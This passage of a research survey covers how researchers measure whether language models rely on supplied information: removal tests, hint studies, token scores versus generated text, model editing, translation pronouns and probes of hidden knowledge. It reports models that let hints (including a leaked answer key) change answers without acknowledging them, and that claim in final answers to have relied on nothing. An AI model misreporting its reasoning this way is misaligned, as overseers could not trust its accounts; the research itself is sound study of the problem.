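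By this measure, the eleven frontier models did little better than guessing when they had to state what their answers relied on. Each model answered 1,708 questions twice, once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one.

| Model | Influential cases | Credited the suggestion when influential | Credited it when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 270 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
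| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 396 | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 266 | 19% | 5% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 237 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 298 | 20% | 9% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 207 | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 126 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 191 | 11% | 3% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 282 | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 225 | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 184 | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

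Plain accuracy would be misleading here because suggestions influenced the answers to only about 4–12% of the prompts, so a model that always denied relying on them would be right most of the time. How often a model credited an influence also depended on the source of the information. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited user suggestions in 8% of the cases where they were influential, but it credited an answer key in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) in 92% of the 40 cases where the key was influential.

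Training on labels from the removal test improved these statements. Among answers that agreed with the suggestion, where the matching rule can do no better than chance, the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B rose from 0.52 to 0.74 on the same 1,708 questions. A model can therefore learn, to some extent, to distinguish agreeing with a suggestion from depending on it, but its statements still often differ from that test's labels.

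### Hints and stated reasoning

Experiments on chain-of-thought reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, use the same comparison. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the approach to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. These features changed models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

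Young applied the method to twelve open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option chosen at random. In one version, a Stanford professor favoured that option. In others, the model had supposedly chosen it in an earlier conversation, or someone had obtained it by unauthorised access to the answer key. A hint counted as having influenced the model if two conditions held:

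answer with hint ≠ answer without hint

answer with hint = option named by the hint

Because the hints are always wrong, agreement with the hint and dependence on it rarely occur separately, but the results don't show how models treat correct hints. The rule also compares single answers and leaves no borderline cases unscored. All 41,832 runs were either unhinted or hinted, so they don't measure how often an irrelevant sentence would change an answer. Chance changes probably explain little of the overall result, because a random switch away from the right answer would land on the hinted option only a third of the time, while the models' average influence rates ranged from 20% to 45%. Chance could matter for the weakest hint, which moved the wrong option to position A without adding any text. That hint met the rule's two conditions in 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3%.

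Answers influenced by a hint are then checked for whether their reasoning acknowledges it. Reasoning can mention a hint without relying on it, as in "The professor says B, but let me work it out", which presents the answer as independent. Young used two methods. The first counted any match for phrases such as "the professor believes" as an acknowledgement, and a panel of three judges decided the remaining cases. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case by whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer.

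| Type of hint | Phrase search, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Expected answer of an automated grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Answer key obtained without authorisation | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The professor's opinion produced the largest gap between the two methods. It seems to be the hint that models acknowledge most often under the first method, but only the supposed earlier answer ranks lower under the second. This is what one would expect if models often discuss the opinion without acknowledging that it determined their answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of influenced cases, nearly twice the share that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints,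 a possible update to the model and a broader criterion. These percentages are therefore hard to compare across studies unless the hints and the judge are the same.

### Four conditions for evidence

When the information is a set of documents, an experimenter may also want to know how much of the available benefit a model obtains. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, tests the same model on the same questions in four conditions: no evidence, a full long context, passages chosen by a search system, and "oracle" evidence, which consists of only the passages that human annotations mark as necessary. The resulting score, called ONCU, is:

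ONCU(c) = (S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

S is the average answer score, measured here by word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and c is either the full context or the retrieved passages. The formula gives 0 if the model did no better than without evidence and 1 if it did as well as with the oracle passages.

The subtraction matters because two models with the same score may have gained very different amounts. If both score 0.60 with documents, but one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50 without them, the first gained five times as much. Qwen2.5-14B obtained these scores on artificial long texts and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages:

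| Condition | Artificial texts | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.000 | 0.241 |
| Full context | 0.538 | 0.733 |
| Retrieved passages | 0.975 | 0.590 |
| Oracle evidence | 0.903 | 0.767 |

For HotpotQA, these averages give an ONCU of 0.94 with the full context and 0.66 with retrieved passages. Xia instead computes the ratio for each group of similar questions and averages the results, which gives 0.91 and 0.64. The search system returned only three passages per question and probably missed some of the necessary facts. On the artificial texts, ONCU was higher with retrieved passages (0.98) than with the full context (0.58). In a further test with artificial texts, the same model's full-context ONCU fell from 0.999 at about 4,000 tokens to 0.163 at 32,000. It would be misleading to call this model good or bad at using its context without giving the context length.

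The ratio has no meaning when oracle evidence brings no improvement. This happened in 9 of the 38 HotpotQA groups for Qwen2.5-14B, where the model averaged 0.698 both with the oracle passages and with no evidence. Xia leaves such groups out of ONCU and reports ordinary scores alongside it, so ONCU describes only questions where evidence can help. Oracle passages also do not always produce the best score. On the artificial texts, the model did better with retrieved passages, perhaps because they included useful surrounding text. Xia caps the ratio at 1 in the main results.

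ONCU measures improvement in correctness, whereas the removal test detects when a model adopts a suggested answer, right or wrong. If documents correct twenty answers and make twenty correct ones wrong, average correctness does not change, even though forty answers depended on the documents. Xia therefore draws conclusions only about differences between conditions, not about what produced an individual answer.

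### Where in the output to look

Even in a complete output, a model may mention an answer early and retract it later. For example, "It might be Lyon, but the contract names Paris, so send it to Paris" contains "Lyon" but recommends Paris. Researchers should read the final answer to find the model's decision, and everything before it to find out whether the notice entered the reasoning.

A model's reasoning and its final answer can contradict each other about what the model relied on. Zhou and colleagues asked their trained Qwen3-8B which leader Ramón Mercader assassinated, and added a false tag that named Fidel Castro as the verified answer. In its reasoning, the model drafted a statement that it had relied on the tag. It then answered "Fidel Castro" and stated that it had relied on nothing. After training, the final statement contradicted such a draft in 26% of the responses that contained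 one. When the researchers instead trained the model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer.

Young found a similar divide with a keyword search for acknowledgements of the hint. When a hint had influenced the model, the search matched 87.5% of reasoning traces and 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but part of the gap may arise simply because a short reply to a multiple-choice question has little room to discuss a hint. Either way, someone who sees only the final answers would miss most of the hints' influence.

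Giving judges only part of a reasoning trace can also change a result. The three-judge panel in Young's study received only 4,000 characters of each trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens of English. The median trace from OLMo-3-7B-Think was 3,818 tokens, so the panel could easily have missed an acknowledgement near the end.

An answer may also be incomplete because the model reached its token limit. Zhou and colleagues exclude such answers, while Xia counts any output that doesn't fit the required format as wrong. The choice makes little difference to the results when failures are rare, as they were in both studies. Suppose, however, that a long document makes a model reason for longer, so that 30 of 100 answers are incomplete, 60 name Lyon and 10 name Paris. The share for Lyon is 86% if the researcher excludes the incomplete answers and 60% if they count as failures. If all the answers without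 the document are complete, comparing answers with and without it partly measures the effect of length.

### Two sources for one answer

The removal test has a blind spot when two sources support the same answer, a situation known as overdetermination. Suppose the notice and a letterhead both place the office in Lyon, and the model would otherwise choose Paris:

| Notice | Letterhead | Answer |
|---|---|---|
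| present | present | Lyon |
| absent | present | Lyon |
| present | absent | Lyon |
| absent | absent | Paris |

Removing either source alone doesn't change the answer, so the test labels both non-influential, although the model would not have chosen Lyon if both were missing. The label is right if the user wants to know what would happen without the notice, but wrong if the user takes it to mean that the answer came from the model's own knowledge. Removing both sources together reveals their influence in this case, but the number of combinations doubles with every added source. Ten sources have 1,024 combinations, and generating four answers for each would require 4,096 runs. Zhou and colleagues note that detecting sources that matter only jointly would require testing such combinations. In their own tests with several sources, the sources gave conflicting answers, which avoids overdetermination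 within the prompt.

A model can also draw on what it learned in training, which removing information from the prompt does not erase. Zhou and colleagues describe a case in which the model, in its reasoning, did not recognise the phrase "Quality Vandal" and deferred to a search result. Three of the four answers generated without that result were still the same, so the test labelled it non-influential. This response may have relied on the search result even though the model usually didn't need it. The label describes what the model tends to do over repeated runs, so it can't establish how the model reached one answer.

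A researcher can sometimes separate the effects of two agreeing sources by altering one of them. If the notice gives the destination as Lille while the letterhead still gives Lyon, an answer of "Lille" shows that the notice can determine the model's answer. But the change also introduces a conflict between the sources, and the model may give the notice more or less weight than it did when they agreed.

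## Cases where token scores misreport the answer

Some studies of multiple-choice testing, model editing and machine translation have measured the same items both by reading token scores and by letting the model write. In all three fields, the scores often predicted the generated text poorly. In other tasks, though, scores can reveal knowledge that doesn't appear in the text.

### Letters and replies in multiple-choice tests

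Researchers who give models multiple-choice questions often don't read the reply. They look at the probabilities for its first token, ignore everything except the option letters, and record the most probable letter as the model's choice:

choice = the letter a in {A, B, C, D} with the highest p(a | x)

Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90, "C" 0.04 and "A" 0.02. The recorded choice is C, the most probable of the four letters. But the model will usually begin with "Sure" and may then explain why the answer is A. The rule doesn't account for how small the four letters' total probability is.

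Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the recorded letter differs from the choice in the text. They asked six chat models (three sizes of Llama 2 and three models from Mistral) 414 survey questions about public issues, each ten times with the options in different orders. To find the choice in the text, they trained a classifier on hand-labelled replies. It was right for 99% of the test replies, while string matching was right for 55%.

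For the smallest Llama 2 model, the letter with the highest token score disagreed with the generated answer 66.2% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the largest. Many of the mismatches came from refusals, since the smallest model declined to answer about half the questions, but a considerable share did not. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six but did not eliminate it.

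Token scores became a worse guide to the models' answers when the prompt included a sample question that ended with "Answer: C". With the sample, the first-token rule recorded C for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the researchers only told the model to start with a letter. The answers in the model's text were spread much more evenly across the options. The sample had apparently made "C" a likely first token whatever the question.

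The mismatch also affects accuracy. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested models on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and told them to answer with only a single letter.

| Model | Letter and text disagree | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
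| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Gemma scores only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing when judged by its first token, but nearly as well as Mistral when judged by its generated text. The first-token score is misleading because Gemma usually began its reply with "Answer:" and gave the letter afterwards.

Mistral's two accuracies are almost equal, even though the letter and the text disagreed on one question in ten. When they disagreed, each method was right about as often as the other, so the differences cancelled out in the average. Anyone checking whether a hint changed a particular answer would still reach the wrong conclusion on some of those questions.

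When Wang and colleagues shuffled the options, the text answers also varied less than the first-token answers for Gemma, but not for Mistral. They measured this variation by entropy, which is 0 bits if the answer never changes. Gemma's entropy was 0.87 by first token and 0.56 by text, while Mistral's was 0.52 by both. Low entropy doesn't always mean the measurement is good, because a model that refuses a survey question every time also has an entropy of 0. The text doesn't always give the higher score, either. *My Answer is C* reports that Llama-2-7B refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so it got none of them right when judged by its text.

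All these models date from 2023 or early 2024, and the figures mainly reflect how reliably they opened a reply with a letter. Newer models may follow that instruction better, and models that write out their reasoning first don't open with a letter. A researcher using first-token scores today needs to measure the mismatch on replies from the model being studied.

### Facts edited into the weights

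Model editing changes a small part of a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. It is a convenient test case because researchers know which fact they added and can compare the edited model with the unedited one.

Researchers often score an edit by teacher forcing. They count how many of the new answer's T tokens rank first when the question x and the correct earlier tokens are in place:

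match = (number of tokens yₜ that rank first after x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / T

Suppose an edit is meant to make the model name the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as someone's employer, and that each word is one token. The edit fails, so the model would still write "Carnegie Mellon University". Under teacher forcing, the model gets the first token wrong, but the researcher then supplies "Massachusetts", which makes "Institute", "of" and "Technology" easy to predict. The failed edit scores 75%. In free generation, the wrong first token leads to a wrong answer, which scores zero.

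In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues measured this effect in an unedited Llama-3-8B. They took 2,000 factual questions from ZsRE, a dataset common in editing research, and had a judge compare the model's replies with the reference answers. The replies agreed with the reference for only 33% of the questions. Under teacher forcing, 40.6% of the reference tokens ranked first for the questions the model answered correctly and 37.6% for the rest, so the score hardly distinguished facts the model could state from facts it couldn't.

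A stricter rule, which required every token of the reference answer to rank first, did no better. It passed 0.5% of the correctly answered questions and none of the others, because the model rarely worded its reply exactly like the reference.

If every token of the reference answer ranks first under teacher forcing, greedy decoding will reproduce that answer. Teacher forcing therefore inflates the score only when some tokens match and others don't. Even with a full match, the score doesn't measure what the model writes after the reference answer ends.

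Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared the usual scoring with conditions closer to ordinary use. They tested six editing methods on three open models and built a benchmark, QAEdit, from three question-answering datasets. Averaged over methods and models, the success rate on QAEdit was 95.6% under the usual scoring and 38.9% under the realistic conditions. The paper's headline figure of 38.5% is for Llama-2-7B alone. The average on the older ZsRE benchmark also fell, from 95.6% to 43.8%, so the new questions were not the main reason for the drop.

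To find the cause, Yang and colleagues varied one condition at a time on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8B. Their results are arranged below so that each row adds one change to the row above it, and each column is an editing method.

| Conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Prompt includes a task instruction | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
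| Model generates freely | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Judge replaces token matching | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

Free generation lowered the scores by 8 to 38 percentage points. The last change, letting the model decide when to stop, had a larger effect for every method except GRACE. Until then, the researchers had cut off each output at the length of the reference answer, which removed anything the model wrote after that point. The size of each effect also depends on the order in which the changes are made. With only the question in the prompt, free generation lowered ROME's score by less than two points, while letting the model decide when to stop lowered FT-M's from 100% to 20.2%.

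Some of the text that the cutoff had hidden was false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". In other cases, a model gave the right name and then kept repeating it. A model that does this has used the edited fact, even if its answer is poor. The last row of the table therefore measures answer quality as well as dependence on the edit.

### New answers against old ones

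Another common score counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the new answer doesn't rank first. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, required an exact token match instead. They applied nine editing methods to Llama-3-8B, with 2,000 edits per dataset. The stricter rule lowered success rates from about 99% to 96–98% on the Multi-Counterfact dataset, and from 92–99% to 65–78% on Wiki-Counterfact.

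The gap between the two rules was much larger on negated test sentences. If an edit has changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". On Wiki-Counterfact, the new answer was more probable than the old one after 76–81% of the negated sentences, but the exact-match rate was only 4–8%. So in at least two-thirds of cases, the new answer was more probable than the old one but was not the model's top answer.

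Under exact matching on Multi-Counterfact, between 67% and 77% of the negated sentences still led to the new answer. The edited models accepted the new fact as true in 46–77% of cases when it was written as a statement, although they had completed the original sentence with the new answer in 96–98%. Liu and colleagues conclude that editing creates an association between a name and an answer without teaching the model the fact. Some of the errors on negated sentences may instead occur because the model handles "not" badly in general, in which case it would make similar mistakes with unedited facts.

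Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, give a name to such cases. They speak of surface compliance when an edited model writes the new answer in free generation but doesn't choose it from a list that also contains the old one. They tested three recent editing methods on 1,000 facts with Llama-3-8B:

| Model | Tokens matched, teacher forcing | Exact match, free generation | Judge accepts reply | New answer chosen from list |
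|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% | 37.3% |

The three methods score similarly under teacher forcing, but their scores are almost 20 points apart in free generation and even further apart when the model chooses from a list. After editing with UltraEdit, the model wrote the new answer more than three times as often as before, but chose it from the list hardly more often.

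RLEdit's figures are much lower with the judge than with exact match, even though the judge also accepts paraphrases. The judge had instructions to reject answers that repeat themselves, which may explain part of the difference.

Gu and colleagues infer that RLEdit and UltraEdit changed the model's output without replacing the information it had stored. But their test shows the model the old answer, which may make that answer more likely. The wording of the list also affects the results. Across several other versions, the unedited model chose the new answer in 38–51% of cases on average, so small differences from 33.7% mean little.

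A choice from a list is also an output. A model with surface compliance uses the edited fact, in the behavioural sense, when it answers an open question but not when it picks an option. An edit that succeeds with one form of question may therefore fail with another, even if the researcher reads the generated text correctly each time.

### Pronouns in machine translation

Translators often need information from an earlier sentence. English "it" becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the grammatical gender of the noun it stands for. In "The prototype has passed every test, sir. It's working", "it" should become "er" because "Prototyp" is masculine. A system that translates the second sentence by itself lacks the information needed to choose the pronoun.

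Researchers have usually tested this ability with contrastive tests. They take a correct translation y⁺, make a wrong version y⁻ by changing the pronoun, and check whether the system gives the correct one a higher probability. The system doesn't have to translate anything. Since the two versions are identical up to the pronoun, at position k, the terms for all earlier tokens cancel:

log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x) = Σₜ≥ₖ [log p(y⁺ₜ | x, y⁺₁, …, y⁺ₜ₋₁) − log p(y⁻ₜ | x, y⁻₁, …, y⁻ₜ₋₁)]

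The result depends only on how the system scores the pronoun and the words after it, given a beginning that a human translator wrote. The test doesn't show whether the system would ever have begun the sentence that way.

Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023), in *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation*, turned these tests into generative ones. They let the system translate the passage and counted a success if the output contained the right pronoun and no wrong one. For German they used ContraPro, which has 12,000 examples from subtitles, divided equally among the three pronouns.

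The researchers compared systems that differed in which of two sources of training data included whole documents. One source was parallel text, meaning existing texts with their translations, some of them probably by machine. The other was back-translated text, which people wrote in German and a machine translated into English to create training pairs. In a further experiment, the researchers gave the system the human translation up to the word before the pronoun and let it continue.

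| Source of whole documents | Right pronoun scored highest | Right pronoun written freely | Right pronoun written after the human beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 76.5% | 47.8% | 72.2% |
| Parallel text only | 71.6% | 41.9% | 67.5% |
| Back-translated text only | 77.9% | 70.5% | 71.1% |

The differences between systems can be compared across the first two columns, but the scores themselves can't, because the contrastive scores cover all the examples and the generative ones cover only those that need an earlier sentence. By contrastive score, the first and third systems are almost equal. When they translate freely, the third is ahead by nearly 23 points. When they continue from a beginning written by a human, the difference disappears again, because the first system improves by 24 points and the third by less than one. This is strong evidence that the supplied beginning hides the first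 system's weakness.

Post and Junczys-Dowmunt also broke down the results by pronoun. When the noun was in an earlier sentence, the first system produced the right pronoun in 94.3% of cases that required "es", but in only 29.9% of those that required "sie" and 20.7% of those that required "er". It seems to have defaulted to "es", which may be the most frequent of the three in its training data. The third system's figures were 88.8%, 64.7% and 58.8%.

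The generative test can also give wrong results. If a system translates "car" as "das Auto" where the human translator wrote "der Wagen", and then correctly continues with "es" instead of "er", the test would count this as an error. Giving the system the beginning of the human translation may therefore have helped partly by supplying the translator's noun. The researchers acknowledge that the test can penalise a correct sentence that lacks the expected pronoun, or credit a pronoun that refers to something else, and they trust only the large differences.

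Even a correct pronoun doesn't show that the system used the right context, because a system that always writes "es" is right whenever the noun is neuter. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, therefore trained small systems on TED talks with up to five preceding sentences as context. They then replaced those sentences with random tokens and looked for a change in the output, much as in a removal test.

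One of their systems read the context and the current sentence as a single text, and its translations got worse when random tokens replaced the context. Another processed the two separately. It had the highest word overlap with human translations for both German and French, but it did about as well with random tokens as with the real context, so its good translations evidently depended little on the preceding sentences.

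The result for the second system is more conclusive. Random tokens are unlike any real text, so the first system may have got worse partly because they disrupted it. Mohammed and Niculae also estimated how much each input word contributed to the German pronoun. The noun that the pronoun stands for contributed 2.86% in the first system and 0.07% in the second. A large contribution from the context as a whole is less informative. It reached 89.7% in a system that was trained only on single sentences and translated much worse when given context.

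### What a better token score could repair

The answer suggested by a token score can differ from the one the model would generate if the researcher reads the score at the wrong position, compares only the options supplied, or starts the answer with correct text that the model would not have written. These faults can occur together, but they need different remedies.

Reading the score at the wrong position is the easiest problem to correct when a model's replies follow a fixed pattern. Mistral usually started with the option letter, so its first token was a reasonable guide. For less regular models, reading a later token may not be enough. *Look at the Text* tested the second token for Llama 2, which begins its replies with a space, and the third for Gemma. The scores became slightly more robust to changes in the question but remained less robust than the generated answers. A researcher could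 instead find the letter in each finished reply and read the score there, but the reply already shows the choice.

Researchers can also partly fix comparisons between supplied options. They can report the options' total probability, which would have exposed the problem in the "Sure" example. They can also require the target to rank above every other token in the vocabulary, as the binary score in CUB does. Both remedies work well for one-token answers. They work less well for longer answers, because there are too many possible replies to list and many of them are acceptable paraphrases of the target.

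Researchers can't remove the effect of a supplied beginning by changing the score if they keep scoring the same reference text. Even including the probability of the beginning doesn't help. Suppose a sentence has twelve tokens before the pronoun, each with a probability of 0.7, and the right pronoun then has a probability of 0.95. The model will produce that exact sequence only 1.3% of the time, since 0.7¹² × 0.95 ≈ 0.013, but it might produce the right pronoun in nearly all the other sentences it could write. To find out, a researcher would have to add up the results over all those sentences or let the model write some of them.

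Reading the scores at the end of the question removes the need for a supplied beginning. Liu and colleagues (2026) propose this for checking whether an edit has disturbed unrelated facts. They compare the next-token distributions before and after the edit, for example by KL divergence, and need no reference answer. But the problem of position returns, because if the model begins its reply with "The" both before and after the edit, the two distributions may be almost identical even though the names that follow are different.

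## Cases where generated answers miss what a model holds

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that small open models encode but do not express, which they call hidden knowledge. They needed a measure that applies equally to hidden states and token scores, so they defined knowledge as the ability to rank answers. For a question q, take every pair of one correct answer and one plausible but incorrect answer, and let S be any method of scoring an answer:

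K(q; S) = (pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (all pairs)

K is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the researchers used only one wording to save computing time.

External scoring methods use only the model's token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tested the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). For P(True), they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and read the probability of the option letter for "correct". Their internal method was a linear probe applied to the model's hidden state after it had processed the question and a proposed answer.

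The study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and a judge labeled them. The study also added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where the model had not produced it. The table shows Gemma's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

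| Answer | Correct | Probability of answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, so K is 1. But it gives even "Volvo Buses" a score below 0.5, so a researcher who used 0.5 as the cutoff would count all six answers as rejected. K avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

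The probe had a higher average K than any external method in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a K of 0.7 instead of 0.5. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one although none of the samples contained it. That share was 7.2% when the reference answer also had to have a probability below 1%. If 1,000 samples contain no correct answer, the chance of getting one in a single attempt is probably below 0.3%, so more sampling would be an inefficient way to find these answers.

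The researchers also used the probe to pick the best of the sampled answers. This raised average accuracy from 21.2% under greedy decoding to 23.7%. When they added the reference answers to the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0%. Most of the possible improvement therefore came from answers that the models almost never write.

### What the probe may have learned

The probe can't have memorised the test answers, because Gekhman and colleagues removed facts that overlapped with the test set from its training data. They also trained it mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing each correct answer with an incorrect one for the same question. A probe trained on a mixture of easy and hard questions might only learn to recognise which questions the model can answer.

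The comparison with external methods is less conclusive. The researchers define knowledge as hidden only if an internal score beats every possible external score, but they tested only three external scores. They also trained the probe on 2,000 labelled questions and gave the external methods no such training. In the Pythia experiments described earlier, a classifier trained on the logits did as well as one trained on hidden states, so a similar classifier might narrow the gap here too. The results show that the usual token scores miss information that a probe can find, but not that the information is absent from the model's full output distribution.

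The reference answers may also differ from the sampled ones in ways unrelated to the question. For example, a model guessing an obscure person's spouse may invent names, while the reference answer names a real person. A probe that favoured real people would then often rank the reference answer first. A useful control would be to add someone else's real spouse to the candidate answers and check that the probe ranks that name lower than the correct one.

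*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether probes predict a model's correctness better from its own hidden states than from another model's hidden states for the same question. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, the model's own states gave better predictions for factual tasks but not for mathematics. This supports the idea that a model's hidden states contain information about its own factual knowledge, but the same can't be assumed for other tasks.

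*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found that when a model has the relevant knowledge, signals that its answer is correct come mainly from the link between question and answer. When it lacks that knowledge, they come from patterns in the generated answer itself. A probe may therefore recognise a likely error even when the model has no better answer stored. Ranking many answers to one question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, gives better evidence that a model holds a particular fact than judging a single answer does.

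*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) treats it as an open question how reliably internal methods show that a model encodes a fact. It uses a behavioural test instead, counting a model as knowing a fact only if the model answers correctly in a range of equivalent contexts.

### Asking for a judgement

P(True) ranked answers better than the other two external scores in every setting, so asking a model to judge an answer revealed more than measuring how likely the model was to write it. An influential earlier study found the opposite for grammar and plausibility.

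*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing what a model has learned about language. The direct method gives the model "The archer released the" and compares the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview". The other method asks the model which of the two words is more likely to come next, then compares their probabilities after that question. Both methods read token scores, but the second also requires the model to understand the question and relate it to its own predictions.

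Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on predicting words, judging plausibility and recognising grammatical sentences. They compared the models' answers to prompts with direct measurements of the probabilities the models assigned to text. Direct measurement gave the best results in nearly all cases. The two methods agreed less as the task moved further from predicting the next word. For example, asking whether "Every child has studied" is a good English sentence is quite different from comparing its probability with that of "Every child have studied". They conclude that a model may have learned a rule even if it fails when asked about it.

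These models are old, and the prompts contained no worked examples. Hu and Levy excluded ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide their token probabilities. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how well current models answer such questions.

The difference from *Inside-Out* is probably due more to the task. Two sentences that differ by one word are similar in length and style, so comparing their probabilities mostly reflects that word. Factual answers vary in length and in how common their words are, and a correct answer's probability is divided among its wordings. For example, "Volvo Buses" can have a negligible probability because the model would normally write "Volvo". P(True) avoids this problem because the model's verdict has the same form for every answer.

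A small study, *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), also found a mismatch between a model's scores and the uncertainty it expressed. It tested a model of classical Chinese on 92 descriptions of real and invented historical events. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, was 2.39 times as high for invented events as for real ones. But the model used more expressions of uncertainty when answering questions whose answers it knew than when answering those it didn't, because such phrases are a rhetorical convention in classical texts.

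### From hidden state to one word

How much information is lost by the output depends on how many token scores a researcher reads. *What do your logits know?* tested this on three models that accept images. The researchers showed the models scenes of coloured objects, asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", and told them to reply in one word. They then trained probes to predict other facts about the scene, using progressively less of the model's internal information.

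The table gives results for LLaVA-7B. The four middle columns show balanced accuracy for the object in the question, and the last shows the average error in the number of other objects. The tuned lens is the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer.

| What the probe reads | Colour | Shape | Material | Size | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
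| Tuned lens scores for two answer tokens, all layers | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 1.19 |
| Highest final logits, two per layer of the model | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| Two highest final logits | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.78 |
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

A "Yes" or "No" answer carries at most one bit of information. The two highest logits, normally those for "Yes" and "No", reveal almost nothing about the object, but several dozen final logits reveal nearly as much about its colour and shape as the hidden state does.

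The question always named the object's shape and sometimes other attributes, so a probe could partly recover the wording of the question. Probes also recovered attributes that the question left out, though less accurately. Even with only the 20 highest logits for each reply, which is all that many commercial interfaces provide, the probe identified the colour with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.56.

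The researchers report that some of the attributes they recovered do not change the probability of answering "yes" or "no". These attributes do change the scores of less likely tokens, so whether the model uses them depends on what counts as its output. The changed scores could slightly affect which unusual replies appear over thousands of samples. Someone who repeatedly sampled the model could in principle recover information this way, so the researchers treat it as a privacy risk.

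### Memorised text and the decoding rule

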